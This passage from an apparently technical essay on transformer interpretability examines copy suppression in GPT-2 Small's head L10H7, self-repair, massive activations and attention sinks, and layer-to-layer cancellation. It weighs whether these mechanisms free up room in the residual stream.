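McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this mechanism in the weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the stream predicts a token, the head attends more strongly to that token than to any other. These tests used idealised inputs. On real text, a token that the head attended to strongly was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases.

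They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept only its output from the 5% of earlier tokens with the highest predicted probability of coming next and, for each of these tokens, only the part that lowers that token's own logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the predictions.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" leaves open why copy suppression heads form, but offers three theories. The heads might reduce overconfidence, correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or stop the current token from predicting itself in models that share embedding and unembedding vectors. L10H7 does reduce overconfidence, while most other heads increase it, but this could be a side effect. The third theory can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models don't share these vectors and still show copy suppression,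 though more weakly.

None of these theories involves a shortage of room, and the head's behaviour gives little reason to think a shortage plays a part. A confident prediction takes up the same room in the stream whether or not the predicted word has occurred before, but L10H7 can suppress the prediction only if the word has already occurred. Most of the head's effect on the loss also goes directly through the logits. If the head mainly helped by making the stream easier for later components to read, more of its effect should pass through them.

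### Why deleting a writer can seem to do little

Cancellation also explains part of self-repair, the finding that deleting a component that supports the right answer often lowers that answer's logit by much less than the component's direct effect.

Suppose a head raises the logit of "Paris" by 1, and a later component reads this contribution and removes 60% of it. Together they raise the logit by 0.4. If a researcher deletes the head, the later component has nothing to cancel and writes nothing, so the logit falls by 0.4 instead of 1. No component has taken over the head's work, even though the network appears to have repaired 60% of the damage.

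McDougall and colleagues measured this effect on the two-name task that Merullo and colleagues also used. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the next word should be "John". Three mover heads copy this name to the prediction. L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11 partly suppress it. The researchers deleted the mover heads and measured how much each later head's support for "John" over "Mary" rose. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which start copying the name when the mover heads stop.

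According to the researchers, the mover heads entirely control how much the two heads suppress on this task. This case therefore has an identified writer, a removal and a causal dependence between them, which comes close to establishing claim (b) in GPT-2 Small. The suppressing heads respond only partly to the direction that stands for "John", and also to something else that the mover heads write. But "John" is the right answer, so suppressing it makes the model worse on these sentences. This fits a general rule against copying that lowers the loss on ordinary text but sometimes does harm.

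*The Hydra Effect* describes similar behaviour in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then supported the most likely token more strongly, and many later MLP layers opposed it less. The researchers suggest these MLP layers perform an "erasure/memory-management role".

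The weaker opposition is evidence that the MLP layers respond to what the attention layer writes, but it can't show that they do so to free room. The experiment measured only the logit of the most likely token, and an MLP layer that corrects overconfidence would also oppose that token less once the token had less support. The paper calls these first examples "largely anecdotal".

Rushing and Nanda attribute part of self-repair to the final normalisation, which can cause it without any component erasing another's output. If deleting a component reduces the norm of the residual stream, the network divides the stream by a smaller number, so every remaining contribution grows.

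*The Hydra Effect* found that a model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout. Dropout would encourage repair because it randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, so the network has to cope with missing information. Without dropout, the model's MLP layers never had to make up for a missing attention layer in training, so they must cancel attention output for a reason other than repair, one that applies when the network is intact.

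### Very large values that layers write early and remove late

Massive activations are perhaps the clearest case in large models of one component writing content that others use and a later one removes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found them in many models in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, where two of the stream's 4,096 entries reach values of up to about 2,600, while the median entry has a size of about 0.2. The values appear in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32.

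The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text. Setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37% and made its perplexity infinite. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing.

Massive activations seem to serve as a control signal for attention. Many heads put most of their attention on the tokens that carry them, which researchers call attention sinks. Gurnee and colleagues explain how this can switch a head off. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector that the median head brings back from the start token is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends only there adds very little to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports a direct test in LLaMA3 8B. When the researchers stopped the first MLP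 layer from writing to the start token, neither the massive activations nor the attention sinks formed.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or a few late layers remove the massive activations by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In all seven Llama and Qwen models they list, this happens within the last seven layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately. In Llama 3 8B, the last MLP layer does it, so no later neuron or head can use the result.

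Removing the large value does help the unembedding. If the ordinary entries at a token follow a normal distribution with a median size of 0.2, they form a vector of length about 19. A single value of 2,600 makes that vector more than a hundred times as long, and the final normalisation shrinks the other entries by the same factor. Without the removal, the logits at that token would depend almost entirely on a constant.

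This makes other features easier to read, as memory management should, but the massive values cause harm by increasing $\sigma$, not by using up scarce directions. They occupy only two of 4,096 entries. A test of claim (c) should hold $\sigma$ fixed, which would remove most of that harm.

Not all models remove these values. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) describes an ordinary transformer, trained as a baseline, whose massive activations keep rising before the output layer. Perhaps training puts little pressure on a model to remove them, because they affect the prediction at only a few tokens.

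Models can also work without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how they normalise the stream.

| Normalisation | Largest value in the stream | Sink ratio (how common attention sinks are) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before each layer | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each layer | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
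| After each layer, and on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A bounded function of each entry instead | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The three modified models predict text at least as well as the ordinary one, although their largest values are far smaller. Attention sinks remain common in all three. The researchers conclude that massive activations are a by-product of ordinary normalisation, which models use but don't need. If so, components that remove these activations are mostly solving a problem that the network's design creates.

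### Can one cancellation do both?

Evidence that L10H7 prevents repetition doesn't rule out memory management, because removing a feature can both improve a prediction and free room. Suppose "love" remains in GPT-2 Small's stream with strength 5. It makes "love" a more likely next word, and it also adds an error of about $5/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.18$ to the reading of any unrelated feature of strength 1. A component that removes it solves both problems, and training would favour it for both reasons.

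The benefits can still differ greatly in size. McDougall and colleagues estimated them roughly when they separated L10H7's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components. The direct effect was larger, but only two MLP layers and one attention layer come after this head, so its indirect effect could pass through only 6,144 neurons and 12 heads. If a component in the second MLP layer erased a feature, the 30,720 neurons and 120 heads in the ten full blocks after it could benefit.

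The same comparison would be much more informative for an early eraser. A researcher could restore the erased content only in what the unembedding reads, and then only in what later components read. If the first change caused most of the harm, the eraser would mainly be correcting the prediction. If the second did, the researcher would still have to check whether restoring the content made unrelated features harder to read, which would suggest that the eraser frees room.

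### Cancellation in early and middle layers

The reversal between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found is better suited to testing whether components cancel earlier output to free room, because it is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, where many later layers could still use that room.

They also counted corrections at different tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, defining a correction as a pair of neighbouring layers whose outputs had a cosine below −0.1. Line breaks had an average of 12.4 corrections, while the word "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had more corrections than ordinary words. The count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

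Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers correct each other more at tokens whose meaning depends on context. But memory management could produce the same pattern, because a token late in a long text has more earlier tokens to draw information from, so its stream may be more crowded. The marker at the start of a text has no context and had no corrections. Massive activations also typically form there, so their removal seems to be a separate process from these corrections.

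The reversal appears in Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, but not in GPT-2, whose largest version has only 1,600. This counts somewhat against crowding as the cause, because a shortage of room should make the reversal strongest in narrow streams. The models differ in many other ways, though. Patrawala and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and Phi-3, which also lacks the pattern, both apply dropout to the outputs of their attention and MLP layers. This might make it harder for a layer to learn to correct the previous one.

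Identifying which features the layers remove would give better evidence. If each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, as Patrawala and colleagues suggest, the removed features should mostly be ones that the context contradicts. If layers remove features to free room, they should also remove ones that are correct but no longer needed. Patrawala and colleagues propose using automated feature labelling to find out what the corrections contain, which could help decide between the two explanations.
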